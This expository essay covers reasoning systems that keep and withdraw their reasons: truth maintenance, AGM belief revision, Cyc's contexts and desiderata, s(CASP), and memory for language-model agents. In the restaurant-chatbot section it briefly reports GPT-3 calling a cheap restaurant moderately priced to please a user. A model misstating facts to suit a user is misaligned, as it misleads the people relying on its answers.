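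A context here is a consistent set of assumptions together with everything that follows from it, which is narrower than Cyc's notion of context. To check whether a statement holds in a context, the system only has to see whether the context contains one of the sets of assumptions in the statement's label. The justifications show a user the steps of the argument, while the label shows which assumptions the answer ultimately depends on and therefore what would overturn it.

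With n assumptions there are up to 2ⁿ contexts, so 20 assumptions allow about a million, and in the worst case de Kleer's system has to consider all of them. De Kleer thought the system was practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because small nogoods eliminate so many contexts. The nogood {P, B}, for example, rules out every context that contains both P and B, which is a quarter of all the combinations. He argued that it takes some ingenuity to construct a problem that forces the system through every combination, unless the problem really has that many solutions. In practice, however, labels in the standard version tend to grow combinatorially as problems become more complex. A program that needs only one solution may do better with Doyle's design, because de Kleer's takes extra effort to stop it from finding them all.

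### The case against storing reasons

Both systems rest on the assumption that a reasoner should keep its reasons. The philosopher Gilbert Harman disagreed in 1986. According to Doyle, Harman cited experiments in which people rarely remembered the reasons for their beliefs and often kept a belief after its original evidence had been discredited. Harman also held that a person is justified in continuing to accept something until there is a special reason not to. On this view, forgetting the original reason is not itself a reason to drop the belief.

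A theory that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, known as AGM after their initials, shows how belief change can work without stored reasons. It represents a state of belief as a set of sentences and defines three operations. Expansion adds a sentence. Contraction removes one, along with whatever else must go so that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it. Revision adds a sentence and keeps the result consistent, which one can do by first contracting by its negation and then expanding:

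K ∔ α = (K ∸ ¬α) + α

Contraction and revision should lose as little as possible, but logic alone rarely determines what to lose. Someone who has to stop believing "the socket has power and the bulb works" can give up either half. In AGM, this choice depends on an ordering called epistemic entrenchment, which ranks sentences by how reluctant the person is to give them up. Someone who is more reluctant to give up the belief about the socket will give up the belief about the bulb.

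Gärdenfors argued that the entrenchment ordering can take the place of recorded reasons. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If they stop believing that it is raining, whether they should still believe that Oscar is wearing his hat depends on which of two sentences is more entrenched. If "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat" ranks higher than "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat", rain was the only reason for the hat, so they give up the belief about the hat too. If the ranking is reversed, Oscar wears the hat anyway and they keep the belief. Gärdenfors concluded that tracking sources was "intellectually extremely costly" and rarely worthwhile, since justifications are seldom withdrawn.

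Doyle replies that psychological accuracy is the wrong test for a tool. People may prefer a system that reasons differently from them if they do better with it. He also shows that a truth maintenance system can include Harman's principle. The designer gives each new belief an extra justification with "this belief has been directly challenged" on its out-list. The belief then remains even if its original reason is lost.

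Doyle points out that Gärdenfors never compared how much computation the two approaches need. When no justification has an out-list, updating a truth maintenance system takes time at worst proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs. With out-lists, updating can take exponential time, but so can revision with a fixed entrenchment ordering. If the ordering contains all the information in the reasons, keeping it up to date should take about as much computation as maintaining the reasons. This part of the argument is weaker, since Doyle admits that he has no precise analysis of how much computation such updates need, and he was defending his own design.

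His argument that the ordering cannot replace reasons is more convincing. Under the definition that Gärdenfors discusses, one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second. When a belief has two independent reasons, one can give up either and still keep the belief, so neither counts as a reason. If a lamp has both mains power and a battery, a person who asks why the program predicts that it will light would get no answer.

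*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent, a question Doyle had left open. This weakens any claim that a system must store reasons in order to withdraw the right conclusions. The case for storing them rests more on convenience and explanation, since a system that has kept its inferences can report them without having to reconstruct them from a ranking.

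### Memory for language-model agents

Gärdenfors's claim that justifications are seldom withdrawn looks doubtful for software agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by publishing code, often over many sessions. An agent keeps notes in a separate store and retrieves a few of them for each request. Suppose it checks a software library and notes that the library passed. The library uses a component signed with a digital key. Weeks later the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and later still asks the agent to publish the library. The note was true when the agent wrote it, but it doesn't mention the key.

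In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated long histories of this kind. An agent with ordinary notes published 62% of the objects that should have failed because of something they depended on. The rate rose from 55% when the failure was one step away to 71% at three or more steps. Showing the agent more of its notes helped only partly. Even when the retrieved notes mentioned the failure, the agent published 199 of the 318 affected objects it decided on without a new check.

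The remedy, Tether, adds one field to each note about a check, listing the exact versions that the result depends on. A language model fills it in after each session. Before the agent reads its notes, an ordinary search follows these links through the whole store and changes "passed" to "unsettled" wherever a result depends on something that has failed. As in Doyle's system, withdrawing a result does not make it negative, so the agent has to check again. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the objects that depended, directly or indirectly, on something that had failed.

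The agent with Tether made 37% fewer checks than one that verified everything, though more than twice as many as the agent with ordinary notes. Cancelling every earlier result after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether, because it discarded results that still held. Tether also withdrew 9.6% of the passing results for objects that were still sound, because it treats any newer version of a component as a reason to check again. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) notes more generally that requiring valid support for every update prevents errors from spreading but can hold back useful updates that nobody has yet certified.

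Wang and colleagues also tried giving the agent the supporting records and letting it work out the consequences. It then published 2.6% of the failing objects, compared with 0.3% when a simple program did the withdrawing and hid the links. But when the links are hidden, the agent has no access to the reason a result has become unsettled, so it can't pass that reason on to the user. The store contains the reason, and a designer could display it separately.

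Tether works only if the language model records the dependencies. In the main tests, each dependency appeared in the same message as the request for a check, and the model captured almost all of them. When dependencies arrived in a different session, the share of failing objects the agent published rose to between 9% and 22%. The agent published 40 of the 81 objects whose recorded chain was missing a link, but only one of the 370 whose chain was complete. When a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, did both the writing and the acting, the rate was 30% even in the main tests. Logging everything the agent reads would not fully solve this. *MemShift* (2026), which considers users who withdraw consent to the use of their data, finds that a log of what a system read only approximates what its stored conclusions depend on.

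Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, avoid this difficulty by supplying the dependencies by hand. When a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, for example, their system marks the old address as superseded and restaurant tips based on it as needing verification. It deletes nothing, because the user may later ask where they used to live. The system made 3 errors on 300 questions, while the best rival made 29. A method that had a language model overwrite old notes correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past.

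However, most of PACMI's advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Without the part that passes changes on to dependent notes, errors rose from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each test case had only six old notes, and the agent usually retrieved five items, nearly always including the new fact, so it could often notice the conflict without help. The links made a much larger difference in the Tether experiments, where the failure and the affected note were often far apart.

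## Cyc and the sixteen desiderata drawn from it

A truth maintenance system can withdraw the conclusion that a lamp will light, but only if someone has already written down that lamps need power. MYCIN also depended on what its developers thought to include. *Context in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a patient with alarming dehydration, which should affect any prescription but which MYCIN could not take into account.

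In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to give programs the everyday knowledge they lacked. His team, which later became the company Cycorp, spent four decades writing down common sense by hand in a logical language called CycL. They looked for facts that writers assume readers know. For example, if a horse was led into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but they would take it to mean the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". So the team recorded that animals have heads and that barns have roofs. Their system, Cyc, contains tens of millions of such statements, called assertions.

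Lenat and Marcus based their sixteen desiderata largely on this work. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone.

| Desideratum | What it asks of a system |
|---|---|
| 1. Explanation | Give the reasoning behind any answer, with sources |
| 2. Deduction | Draw the logical conclusions people draw, and notice contradictions |
| 3. Induction | Generalise from cases, and estimate how long a fact stays true |
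| 4. Analogy | Reason from similarities between remote subjects |
| 5. Abduction | Infer the best explanation of an observation |
| 6. Theory of mind | Model what other people, and the system itself, know and can do |
| 7. Quantifier-fluency | Distinguish "every Swede has a king" (the same one) from "every Swede has a mother" |
| 8. Modal-fluency | Reason about beliefs, hopes and possibilities, including beliefs about beliefs |
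| 9. Defeasibility | Revise beliefs and earlier answers when new information arrives |
| 10. Pro and con arguments | Collect the reasons for and against each possible answer, and weigh them where possible |
| 11. Contexts | Reason within, across and about the settings in which statements hold |
| 12. Meta-knowledge and meta-reasoning | Know the sources and limits of its own knowledge, and monitor its own methods |
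| 13. Explicit ethics | Follow principles that everyone affected can inspect |
| 14. Sufficient speed | Answer as quickly as the task requires |
| 15. Sufficient language and embodiment | Converse, perceive and act as well as the task requires |
| 16. Broad and deep knowledge | Have or find the facts it needs, and be able to reason with them |

Explanation, defeasibility, arguments, contexts and meta-knowledge depend on one another. Because most everyday rules have exceptions, a system will often find reasons both for and against an answer. To choose between them, it needs meta-knowledge, such as where each reason came from and how specific it is. Contexts separate statements that only appear to conflict. An explanation needs all of this to show why the system preferred one argument and what would change the result.

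### A chain of reasons

Lenat and Marcus illustrate explanation with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. To determine whether the person is smiling, Cyc-style reasoning assumes that they are not and tries to derive a contradiction. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and someone who sees an event knows who did what. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, and they smile when something makes them happy. This contradicts the assumption, so the person is smiling. The steps of the deduction serve as the answer to "Why?"

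According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc can produce every step of each argument and the origin of each fact and rule used. Templates turn the CycL into stilted but readable English. The first desideratum also includes brevity, so a system should leave out what the user already knows, which requires some theory of mind.

The logic in the example is sound, but its premises are only usually true, since some parents don't smile. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument rather than a proof, and they warn that long chains of such steps can lead to errors. They say Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99% of the time and the exceptions were independent, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time. A user who can see every step can look for a weak one, but can't tell from the chain alone how likely it is to contain one.

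### Exceptions and competing arguments

Almost everything in Cyc is true only by default. Lenat and Marcus point out that even the rule that every person has an older biological mother must have an exception, or there would already have been infinitely many people. The team entered exceptions for individuals and for whole types, and exceptions to those exceptions. For example, teachers are typically sedentary, gym teachers are an exception, and a particular gym teacher may be an exception to that.

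Defaults also reduce the number of rules that have to be written. To conclude that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals, a program could use a rule that no moose is a mouse. Covering 10,000 common kinds of living thing this way would take around a hundred million rules. Cyc instead has a single rule to assume that two biological groups have no members in common if neither is a subgroup of the other.

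The ninth desideratum goes further than the withdrawals in Doyle's system. Lenat and Marcus write that a system in critical applications might need to tell people that it is retracting an answer it gave them earlier. It would then have to store who received each answer as well as what the answer depended on. Their account of Cyc describes the exceptions in detail but no such notices.

When the rules disagree, Cyc collects all the arguments it can find for and against each answer, then applies further rules about which arguments to prefer. Suppose that most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, that most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque, and that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. There is an argument that Fred speaks Spanish at home and another that he speaks Basque. Cyc prefers the second because a more specific argument beats a more general one. The second also beats a weak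 argument that Fred doesn't speak Basque because comparatively few people do.

Preferring the specific argument is sensible because a fact about a small group often reflects whatever makes that group unusual. But the preference doesn't help when a premise is false. Most people in Vitoria actually speak Spanish at home, so a system that took the example as fact would probably be wrong about Fred, though its explanation would show the user which premise to correct.

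Specificity also can't settle a dispute when neither group contains the other. If Fred works at a company where most employees speak English at home, the company and the city each support a different answer. Other rules of thumb may then apply, but these can conflict as well. Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, considers a short argument from a novice and a long one from an expert, where one rule prefers short arguments and another prefers experts. His solution is a second layer of rules:

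(shorter A1 A2) ⇒ (prefer A1 A2)

P1 ⇒ (overrides PREF1 PREF2)

The first line means that the system should prefer argument A1 to argument A2 if A1 is shorter. The second means that one preference takes priority over another under condition P1. Someone still has to decide that expertise matters more than brevity, but that decision is now written down, so a user can see and dispute it. Some later systems give each argument a numerical strength instead.

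### When a conclusion carries over to another context

Cyc doesn't need to weigh many apparent conflicts because it can store the statements in different contexts. For example, it can contain both the statement that there are Jedi in *Star Wars* and the statement that there are none in the real world. Cycorp's glossary entry *Microtheory* defines a context as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions. According to Doug Foxvog, a former Cycorp employee, the context for a novel can include a general scientific context and add the events that are true only in the story. Contexts can also keep different customers' data separate.

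Contexts also keep rules short. Lenat lists dozens of assumptions behind the rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella", for example that the person has a free hand, owns an umbrella, is not running a marathon or scuba-diving, and is not facing a hurricane. If many rules share these assumptions, whoever writes the rules can attach them once to the context instead of repeating them in every rule.

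If Cyc only filed its assertions in separate drawers, it could not use a fact from one context in another. The computer scientist John McCarthy worked out a formal treatment of this problem, and R. V. Guha built the first version of Cyc's context mechanism. McCarthy, in *Notes on Formalizing Context*, published in 1993, adopts Guha's notation. The basic formula is

c₀ : ist(c, p)

which means that, from the point of view of an outer context c₀, the proposition p is true in context c. In the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, Holmes is a detective. In the context of American legal history, Holmes is a Supreme Court justice. The maiden name of the justice's mother was Jackson, whereas the question has no answer for the detective.

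A program can "enter" a context, use what is true there, draw a conclusion and leave again. If p holds in c, and q follows from p inside c, the program leaves with ist(c, q). Moving a statement into a different context is called lifting, and McCarthy gives this rule for it:

specializes(c₁, c₂) ∧ ¬ab₁(p, c₁, c₂) ∧ ist(c₁, p) ⊃ ist(c₂, p)

If c₁ is a more specialised version of c₂, and p is true in c₁, then p is true in c₂, unless something is abnormal about p in this case. A matching rule carries p from c₂ to c₁. Both are default rules, so reasoning across contexts is defeasible.

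Often the statement has to change form as it moves. McCarthy's example is a small theory about stacks of blocks. It has a rule that a block on another block is above it, and it doesn't mention time. A program can still use the theory to reason about a particular moment, S₀:

1. In the outer context, the program has the fact on(A, B, S₀): block A is on block B at S₀.
2. A lifting rule translates this into the simpler statement on(A, B), which is true in a special context for S₀.
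3. The program enters that context, where the small theory also holds, and concludes above(A, B).
4. It leaves the context and translates the conclusion back into above(A, B, S₀).

Guha considered similar changes in how precise a statement is. In a loose context, it may be enough to say that a new graduate is happy. A more careful context requires saying what the person is happy about (the graduation), and the most precise one requires stating the fact that pleases them (that they have graduated).

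Lenat's 1998 paper applies the idea to assumptions. When a statement moves to a context that does not share one of its assumptions, the assumption becomes an explicit condition. For example, members of the Heaven's Gate cult believed that a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. A newspaper editorial could not state this as a fact, but it could say that if the cult's beliefs are right, there is a UFO behind the comet. Moving a statement into a more specific context is easier, because what is true of sporting events is by default true of baseball games, unless something in the baseball context overrides it.

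The condition that must be added to a rule depends on the context it is moved to. Lenat imagines an infantry context in which everyone is by default a man, with a rule that almost everyone over 30 has a wife. In a military context without the assumption about sex, the rule becomes "almost every man over 30 has a wife". In a civilian context that still assumes everyone is male, it becomes "almost every infantry soldier over 30 has a wife". In a context with neither assumption, the rule needs both conditions. A program that copied the rule unchanged would apply it to people it was never meant to cover.

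By Lenat's own account, the mechanism that Cyc introduced in 1989 was inadequate. Lifting took so much computation that the team allowed only trivial cases of it. If the rule "if P then Q" was in one context, the fact P was in another, and a user asked about Q in a third, Cyc would fail to conclude Q unless both the rule and the fact could be lifted into the third context. People entering knowledge also struggled to choose the right context, and some put everything into a few enormous ones.

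Lenat proposed to describe each context by its position on twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture, topic, level of detail and who believes the statements, so that a program could compare two contexts one dimension at a time. Time alone raises hard questions, such as how long a fact stays true. If Billy was in pain when he sprained his ankle, he was probably still in pain ten seconds later, but not two years later. Lenat suggested linking each assertion to one of a few standard curves for how long such a fact is likely to last. The paper states that this design should make Cyc faster, but reports no measurements.

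Twenty-five years later, Lenat and Marcus report about 10,000 named contexts, plus functions that create others as needed. They still describe the case where P holds in one context and "if P then Q" holds in another as one of the most important. They say Cyc has rules for deciding where Q should hold, but they do not state those rules.

### Knowledge about its own knowledge

The twelfth desideratum is the broadest of the five, and Lenat and Marcus say that contexts and argumentation could count as parts of it. A system should know the sources and limits of its knowledge, and it should not present a wild guess as confidently as a well-supported answer. It should be able to pause partway through a problem and consider whether its method is working. It should also be able to explain why its conclusions have changed since yesterday, work out in advance what would change them again, store those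 scenarios and watch for signs of them.

McCarthy's contexts offer one way to store reasons. In 1993 he observed that his belief that George Bush was president included his reasons for it, such as that day's news. A program could store the belief and those reasons in an outer context, then enter an inner context containing only the plain statement and reason with that. When it left the inner context, it would need to attach a suitable record of origins to any new conclusion. One of Lenat's twelve dimensions similarly records the source or kind of justification behind everything in a context. If a source turned out to be unreliable, a program could find all the statements that came from it.

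CycL can express such records because it allows statements about other statements, and about what the reasoning program is trying to do at any moment and why. But this doesn't guarantee that Cyc's self-knowledge is accurate. Lenat and Marcus discuss Cyc's speed, breadth, contexts, defaults and arguments, but give no comparable account of how well Cyc can judge the limits of what it knows.

### The theorem prover that never finished

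Speed is the fourteenth desideratum, and Cyc's approach to it affects the others. A simple logic lets a program reason quickly but cannot express a sentence such as "Ukraine hopes that the U.S. believes that Putin plans to...". CycL can express it, but a general reasoning program is extremely slow in such an expressive language.

Lenat's team responded by separating what Cyc knows from how it computes an answer. Each assertion has a clear form in CycL, at what they call the epistemological level. At the heuristic level, Cyc may also store the same information in other forms that suit particular kinds of problem, and it has specialised reasoners to work on them. For example, one reasoner applies the quadratic formula and another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The most efficient reasoner that can make progress on a problem does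 so, and the process repeats until Cyc solves the problem or runs out of time. When Cyc gave the right answer too slowly, the team showed its chain of reasoning to experts, asked how they avoided so much work, and often built a new reasoner from the reply.

Cyc had a general theorem prover as a last resort. Eventually the team noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, over decades. They switched it off in about 2013. Lenat writes in a footnote that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

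The episode casts some doubt on the claim about meta-knowledge, because a system that monitored its own methods well would have detected a method that never worked before people did. Users also cannot conclude that there is no argument against an answer just because Cyc finds none, since its specialised reasoners may be unable to reach one in time. Likewise, if Cyc fails to derive an exception, a wrong default conclusion can remain in place. Switching off the prover did not create this problem, since the prover was not returning answers anyway.

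The specialised reasoners complicate explanation too. If a user asks whether Austin is in the Milky Way, one reasoner looks up the answer in a single step, because it has already stored everything that follows from its facts about location. A useful explanation would say that Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States, and so on up to the galaxy. Those steps justify the answer, but the reasoner didn't go through them when the user asked. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc supplies a complete trace of its reasoning, but they don't explain how it handles stored results like this one.

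### What outsiders could establish

Lenat co-wrote the list and created Cyc, the system that the paper compares with it. The paper includes no scores or error rates for Cyc on any of the sixteen desiderata. In 2015, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had already written that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents and abilities, and that outsiders could hardly tell what the project had accomplished. Cycorp released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc in 2001 but stopped distributing it in 2017, and it never published the full system. Researchers have since scored an open system, s(CASP), against the same list.

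The clearest case for Cyc's explanations comes from a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical analysis had linked mutations in patients' DNA to their diseases, but many of the links were noise. For each link, Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain it. In one example, a mutation affected a nearby gene and its protein, and some ten steps later interfered with the normal breakdown of bone, causing early osteoporosis. Such a chain led to further predictions, such as slightly raised vitamin D in the patient, which researchers could check in the patient database. This is a good use of an explanation, because a false chain would probably lead to a false prediction. Lenat and Marcus do not report how many predictions were correct.

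Other accounts of the project describe expectations more than evidence. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that doctors at the same clinic would be able to ask for patients with a particular infection after a heart procedure. The system was supposed to find suitable candidates for a study and give a clear chain of reasoning for each choice. Two decades earlier, Lenat (1995) wrote that he had very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the following ten years.

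The historian Liu judges Cyc more harshly, concluding in *Cyc*, a long essay from 2025, that the project failed. Liu counts 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years of work and 200 million dollars spent, or nearly seven dollars per rule. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever achieved general intelligence, and says Cycorp's secrecy makes the question harder to settle. Cyc's known commercial uses, such as searching medical records and combining databases, resemble services that other companies sell.

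Defeasibility itself added to the work of building Cyc. David Auerbach, in an article excerpted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, gives the example that cats have four legs. Some cats have lost a leg, and a mutant might have five. Specifying rules together with their exceptions became a snowballing burden. Cycorp could not simply hire more people to do it. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total because their work became less coherent.

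Liu's verdict is mainly about general intelligence, which is a much higher standard than giving good explanations. A system could fall far short of human common sense and still show its sources, keep contexts apart and withdraw conclusions properly. McCarthy's and Lenat's published rules for contexts can also be judged without access to Cyc. But Cyc's cost and secrecy count against it as proof that one system can have all these properties at the scale of everyday knowledge, because outsiders could not measure whether it did. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), a paper with 32 authors, notes that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc persists and proposes a new one.

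### Joining Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus presented Cyc's strengths as a remedy for the weaknesses of language models, but some of those weaknesses have since lessened. They reported that ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it. It also failed a question about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Current models handle such questions easily. The broader claim that language models mostly remember and repeat instead of drawing inferences is also out of date. Models now carry out long chains of reasoning and have produced new, computer-checked mathematical proofs.

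Their complaint about provenance still stands, since better performance does not label a model's weights with their sources.

They proposed five ways to combine the two kinds of system:

- **Checking.** Cyc would test a language model's statements and reject false ones. Each system could also try to explain the opposite of what the other had said.
- **Training data.** Cyc would generate millions or billions of obvious truths that people rarely write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe.
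- **Translation.** A language model would turn English into draft CycL, and Cyc would correct it.
- **Inference.** Cyc would derive new consequences from what had been said in a conversation, and pass them to the model.
- **Explanation.** Cyc would supply the reasons and sources that a language model lacks.

Lenat's team had already given the third idea a rough trial. They asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked nearly right at first, but it had the date touching the object and left out "you". Lenat and Marcus thought that even a garbled draft might save work. They also thought Cyc could help improve the model. Cyc could already turn CycL into English, so it could produce any number of English sentences with known CycL translations, which the team could use to correct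 the model.

The fifth idea needs more care than the paper gives it. If a language model answers a question and Cyc then finds a chain of reasons for the answer, the chain may justify the answer well, but it would not explain why the model gave it, since the model did not use the chain. This did not matter in the DNA project, because the researchers wanted to know what caused the disease, not how the statistical program had found the link. But a patient who suspects that a model's advice depended on something irrelevant, such as their name, could not find out from Cyc's reasons.

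Lenat died on 31 August 2023, a month after the date on the paper, and Cycorp does not appear to have published an evaluation of any combined system. A similar arrangement has succeeded in mathematics, where language models write proofs in a formal language and a separate program checks every step. A checker for everyday claims would also have to weigh arguments against each other and decide which context a statement belongs to, which a proof checker never has to do because mathematical rules have no exceptions.

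## s(CASP): an open system measured against the same list

Cyc is proprietary, but s(CASP), a reasoning program from researchers in Spain and Texas, is free to download. In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that s(CASP) meets almost all of Lenat and Marcus's sixteen desiderata, plus two that the paper adds. They also present it as much simpler than Cyc because it relies on a few general mechanisms instead of many specialised reasoners.

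### Working backwards from a question

CASP stands for constraint answer set programming. In answer set programming, a programmer writes rules and a solver works out what follows from them. Under a typical rule, the solver derives A if it can derive B and cannot derive C. In Doyle's terms, B is on the in-list and C is on the out-list.

To check whether a set of statements is an acceptable overall answer, we assume that exactly those statements are true. We then discard every rule with a "not" condition that this assumption violates, and delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The set is a stable model, or answer set, if those rules generate exactly the same set. A program can have several stable models. Suppose Bob goes to the opera if he does not stay at home, and stays at home if he does not go to the opera. These two rules have one stable model in which he goes to the opera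 and another in which he stays at home.

Most solvers, such as the widely used clingo, replace every variable with all its possible values and then search for complete stable models. *CASPR* (2021), which describes an early chatbot built on s(CASP), notes that this approach can make a program exponentially larger and cannot justify a conclusion. s(CASP) works backwards from a question, as MYCIN did, using only the relevant rules. In *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2020), Arias, Carro and colleagues add that Bob always stays at home on Mondays and ask when he can go to the opera. s(CASP) gives a single answer, any day except Monday, while clingo gives 64 models, one for each way of planning the other six days.

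### Two birds and two kinds of "not"

This short program has a default rule about flying, a rule for exceptions, and two birds. The symbol ":-" means "if".

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not abnormal(X).
abnormal(X) :- penguin(X).

bird(tweety).
bird(pengu).
penguin(pengu).
```

If a user asks whether Tweety flies, s(CASP) answers yes. It can also print its proof as a justification tree, which in English would read:

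```
tweety flies, because
    tweety is a bird, and
    there is no evidence that tweety is abnormal, because
        there is no evidence that tweety is a penguin.
```

If the user asks whether Pengu flies, the answer is no. A failed proof has no tree, but the user can ask the opposite question, `not flies(pengu)`. To answer such questions, s(CASP) automatically writes a "dual" of each rule, which states when the rule's conclusion fails. Here, there is no evidence that something flies if there is no evidence that it is a bird, or if it is an abnormal bird. The negated question therefore succeeds, with its own tree:

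```
there is no evidence that pengu flies, because
    pengu is a bird, and
    pengu is abnormal, because
        pengu is a penguin.
```

This shows only that the program cannot prove that Pengu flies. To state the stronger claim that Pengu does not fly, s(CASP) uses a minus sign, `-flies(pengu)`. The programmer has to supply grounds for that claim, such as a rule that penguins do not fly. If a program can prove neither a statement nor its minus version, the statement's truth is unknown. Lenat and Marcus ask for this distinction in their item on deduction.

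The distinction matters in a program that Arias and colleagues use to test their explanations. It encodes about 80 pages of guidelines on chronic heart failure. When it recommends ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug, part of the reason it gives is that there is "no evidence" that the patient is pregnant or has a history of angioedema, a dangerous swelling. From this wording, the doctor can see which parts of the advice depend on gaps in the record and check them. Printing the trees made the program at most 15% slower.

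A justification tree includes only what the answer needed, which keeps it short but can mislead. In another example, a program recommends an implanted lens for Peter, a short-sighted student, and the tree shows that laser surgery is ruled out because he lacks money. If Peter turned out to have rich parents, the program's rules would make surgery acceptable in one stable model and the lens in another. s(CASP) would still return the lens as an answer, because it needs only one model that supports it, though a reader of the tree might expect the lens to be withdrawn. The user would have to ask about surgery as well to learn that it was now possible.

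### Nemo in two worlds

Tudor and colleagues use these alternative models, or "worlds", to represent contexts. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Non-human animals cannot talk, but human-like cartoon characters can, and Nemo is both a fish and such a character. Taken together as strict rules, these statements contradict each other. The paper describes a solution with two worlds but doesn't print a program. One version would be:

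```
cartoon :- not real.
real :- not cartoon.

talks(X) :- cartoon, character(X).
-talks(X) :- real, fish(X).
swims(X) :- fish(X).

fish(nemo).
character(nemo).
```

The rules for `cartoon` and `real` work like Bob's two plans, so each stable model contains one or the other. s(CASP) can assume the cartoon world and prove that Nemo talks, or assume the real world and prove that Nemo does not talk. Nemo swims in both worlds. The tree shows which world the answer assumes, much as de Kleer's labels show the assumptions behind a conclusion.

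This mechanism is simpler than the contexts of McCarthy and Lenat. The programmer has to decide which rules belong to which world, and there is no equivalent of a lifting rule. Tudor and colleagues note that a program can instead name the context inside the statement, as in `talks(nemo, film)`. The program can then reason about the film and the real world together, but the programmer has to write the lifting rules.

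Worlds can also represent missing information. In a legal example, a program has no evidence either way about whether a household officially counts as a large family, so it considers both possibilities. A user who sees "it is assumed that" in a tree therefore can't tell from those words alone whether the assumption marks a work of fiction or a question that still needs an answer.

### Learning the exceptions from examples

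Cyc's team wrote its exceptions by hand, at great expense, whereas the FOLD algorithms learn default rules and their exceptions from data. *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta, 2017) gives an example in which Tweety and Et fly but Polly and Kitty do not. FOLD starts with the rule that everything flies and searches for a condition that separates the fliers from the others. Requiring fliers to be birds excludes Kitty, but the rule still covers Polly, who is a penguin. FOLD then swaps the two groups and searches for a rule that picks out Polly. It finds "penguin", makes this an exception, and adds "unless abnormal" to the original rule.

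Because FOLD applies the same procedure to the swapped examples, it can find exceptions to exceptions. If an example fits no rule, FOLD lists it individually, which can help people find errors in the data.

The learned rules are easy to read, but like MYCIN's tetracycline rule, they don't include a justification. The examples show that penguins don't fly, but not why. If every penguin in the data lived in a zoo and no other bird did, FOLD could just as easily choose "lives in a zoo" as "penguin" for the exception. A person reading the zoo rule might notice the mistake and correct it.

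### When a language model does the translating

Most users can't write statements such as `bird(tweety)`, which logicians call predicates. In *Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming*, Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, an early language model, to write them. When a user asks their restaurant chatbot for somewhere with curry that isn't pricey, GPT-3 turns the request into a preference for curry and a price range of cheap or moderate. A handwritten rule adds Indian and Thai food. s(CASP) works out what information is still missing and chooses the next question or a restaurant, and GPT-3 puts the reply into English.

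A benefit of this division of labour is that s(CASP) recommends only what the restaurant database supports. When GPT-3 had the same database and ran the conversation alone, it described a cheap restaurant as moderately priced to suit a user who wanted to spend more.

But its justification starts from the predicates, so it does not cover the step from the user's words to them. *Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language* (Zeng, 2025) describes a later version in which a user says they will eat anything except curry. The chatbot records that the user does not want Indian or Thai food, which rules out a Thai salad but allows a Japanese curry house. MYCIN could safely print "You said so" when a fact came from the physician, but that would not be quite accurate here, because the user mentioned only curry.

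Translation errors can also be hard to spot in a finished tree. In a word problem that Rajasekharan and colleagues use, Joan finds 70 seashells, gives some to Sam and has 27 left. The printed tree correctly concludes that she gave Sam 43, but it lists the remaining 27 as Sam's. This may be only a typing error, since the translation printed above the tree correctly lists them as Joan's.

Rajasekharan and colleagues found that GPT-3, after seeing 11 examples, translated 500 restaurant descriptions with 89.33% accuracy. That is about one error in nine, though Zeng concludes that the model is "fully capable" of the task. If a recommendation depended on four translations with independent errors, all four would be right only about 64% of the time.

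Newer models can write whole answer set programs. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had models write programs for puzzles, planning and default reasoning, run them in clingo, and revise them until the models judged the output correct. Of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro approved, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3. On the puzzles, revision cut the number of programs with syntax errors from 360 to 18 across the four stronger models. The number of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer rose slightly, from 117 to 127. These failures are more dangerous than syntax errors because a solver can still produce a valid proof from an incorrect program.

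The same experiments show why answer set programming is worth the effort. The models averaged 92.9% on questions about which conclusions hold in every stable model. They averaged 35.8%, close to chance, when they had to write for a solver whose logic never withdraws a conclusion.

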